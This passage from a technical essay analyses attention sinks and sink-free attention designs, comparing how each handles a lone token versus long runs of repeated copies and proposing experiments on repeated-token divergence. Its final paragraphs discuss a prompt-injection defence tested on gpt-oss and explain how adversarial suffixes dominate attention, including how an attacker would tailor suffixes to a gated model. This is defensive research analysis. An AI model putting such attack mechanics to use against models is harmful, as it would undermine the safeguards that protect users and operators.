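The argument about mixing is stronger, because any deep model may need to keep its tokens distinct, but a gate can do this too. A gate multiplies the contribution of each attention step by at most 1, so a nearly closed gate weakens the same paths between tokens that a sink would. In Qiu and colleagues' best model, the average gate value was 0.116. That model had lower perplexity than the one with a sink, and a gated model also performed much better after the context was extended to 128,000 tokens. These results are strong evidence that long contexts don't require sinks, but heads may still need some way to stay idle.

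Softpick's poor results at 1.8 billion parameters may be due to the removal of sinks. However, Softpick also sets more than 95% of the attention weights to zero and loses weight to negative scores, either of which could hurt quality by itself.

The case for removing sinks rests mostly on quantisation, stability and longer contexts, and the designers don't claim that sinks make models much worse at ordinary tasks. Zuhri and colleagues say sinks are not known to harm performance, and object mainly to the massive activations that accompany them. Qiu and colleagues infer from the similar scores at 32,000 tokens that sinks may do no harm within the length a model was trained on.

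### Telling one token from many copies

A sink-free model may still fail to distinguish a single token from a long run of copies of it. The comparison below applies the reasoning behind Yona and colleagues' convergence theorem to a single head in the first attention layer, and is not taken from the papers on these designs.

Let v be the value of a token x, and s the attention score of x with itself. The first case is x alone, without even BoS before it. The second is the last copy of x in a very long run that follows a fixed prefix. Unless stated otherwise, every copy has the same score s, and the head can attend to the whole text.

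| Design | Output for a lone token | Output after a very long run | Can the layer tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | v | v | No |
| Extra term exp(b) | v / (1 + exp(b − s)) | v | Yes |
| Output gate g | g ⊙ v | g ⊙ v | No |
| Softpick, s above 0 | v | v | No |
| Softpick, s below 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Position vectors in the values | v plus the first position's contribution | v plus an average over positions | Usually |

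The table has no row for a dedicated sink token because it is just another prefix token. Like the other prefix tokens, it gets a smaller share of the weight as the run grows.

If the extra term b equals s, a lone token receives half the attention weight and the extra term receives the other half, which is discarded. With no prefix, ten copies of the token together receive 91% of the weight, and 100 copies receive 99%. With a prefix, it takes more copies to reach the same share, but the limit is the same. The output for a long run of copies therefore approaches v while the output for a lone token stays at half of v, so the theorem's conclusion no longer holds.

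The size of the difference depends on how b compares with s. If s is 5 higher than b, a lone token gets 99.3% of the weight, and the two outputs are almost the same. The first-layer heads that Yona and colleagues found in LLaMA-2 give a token a score close to zero with itself. A model with similar heads and Miller's extra 1 would be a favourable case, because the weight would be about 0.5.

Even then, the network might not use the difference. Suppose that the full value v moves a token 8 units towards the region where first tokens lie, and that the boundary is at 3. A lone token moves 4 units and a copy in a long run moves 8, so both cross the boundary and are marked as first. To exclude the copies, later neurons would also need an upper limit. Long runs are rare in ordinary text, so training may do little to teach the model this limit. The extra term also doesn't help the model count copies,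 since the total weight is almost the same for 1,000 copies as for 1,001.

A short attention window makes repetition more effective. In a layer that sees only the latest 128 tokens, as half the layers of gpt-oss do, a run of 128 copies pushes the prefix out of the last copy's view. With ordinary softmax, the last copy's output would be exactly v, however long the prefix was and however strongly the head favoured it. With the extra term and b equal to s, the copies would receive a total weight of 128/129, or 99.2%, so the output would remain different from a lone token's. The prefix could still influence the last copy through the layers that see the whole text.

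The output gate removes almost all sinks, but it does not resolve the ambiguity between a lone token and repeated copies of it. In a RoPE model, the gate in the first layer depends only on the token, not its position, so it multiplies the outputs for a lone token and for every copy by the same numbers. Because these numbers are at most 1, the gated outputs are never further apart than the ungated ones, and Yona and colleagues' bound still holds. In later layers, the gate depends on hidden states that have already become similar.

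**Softpick** has the same ambiguity, with two complications. First, RoPE can give copies at different distances different scores. Softmax weights still sum to one when this happens, but Softpick weights can sum to less. If half the copies score 1 and half score −1, their total weight is 0.73, whereas a lone token with a positive score gets 1. Second, copies with scores near zero barely dilute the prefix. A copy with a score of 0.01 adds only about 0.01 to the denominator, so 100 of them add about 1. If LLaMA-2's first-layer heads used Softpick with the same scores, it would take many more repetitions to outweigh the prefix.

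The theorem excludes models like GPT-2, whose position vectors give copies of a token different values. The average of those values generally differs from the value at the first position, and adding more copies doesn't remove the difference. But a model with learned position vectors has none for positions beyond its training length, which is a serious limitation for a long-context model.

### What happens when repetition creates no sink

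The comparison suggests a way to measure how much repeated-token divergence is due to sinks. As a run of repeated tokens grows in a gated model, the last copy should still approach the state of a lone token, and so carry less information about the earlier instruction. The model could then stop following that instruction even if no copy attracted unusual attention.

An experimenter could give long repetitions to two models trained identically except that one is gated. The test would measure how much attention the repeated tokens receive, how far their states are from that of a lone token, and how often each model diverges. If the gated model diverged as often as the ungated one, sinks would not be necessary for the failure. If it rarely diverged even though its repeated tokens had come just as close to the lone token's state, sinks would probably be the main cause. Such tests could use the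 code and models released by Qiu and colleagues, and the public weights of gpt-oss.

Most experiments on these designs do not test sink attacks. Qiu and colleagues evaluated their gates on language modelling, standard benchmarks and long contexts, and Zuhri and colleagues evaluated Softpick on benchmarks and quantisation. Kiya and colleagues mention Qwen3-Next and gpt-oss, but all five models they tested with repeated tokens use ordinary softmax attention.

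*Heads of Security* tests a defence against prompt injection on models including gpt-oss. It trains additional gates that raise or lower attention scores according to each token's channel. Adding the same amount to every token's score has no effect in ordinary softmax, but in gpt-oss it shifts weight between the tokens and the discarded term. The method therefore gives the discarded term its own gates, which start at the same value as the others so that the model's behaviour is unchanged before training. The learned bias b stays frozen throughout. Because the experiment tests a defence added to gpt-oss, it can't show whether b itself makes the model more resistant.

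There is little reason to expect sink-free designs to stop adversarial suffixes. A suffix succeeds by dominating what the template tokens receive, and a single gate for a whole head scales every contribution by the same factor. If the suffix contributes 0.25, the request 0.15 and BoS 0.06, a gate of 0.2 reduces them to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.012, and the suffix still contributes the most. Gates could reduce the suffix's share by closing the heads that attend to it and leaving others open. But an attacker who can run the gated model would search for a suffix on that model, which would tend to select strings that keep those heads open.
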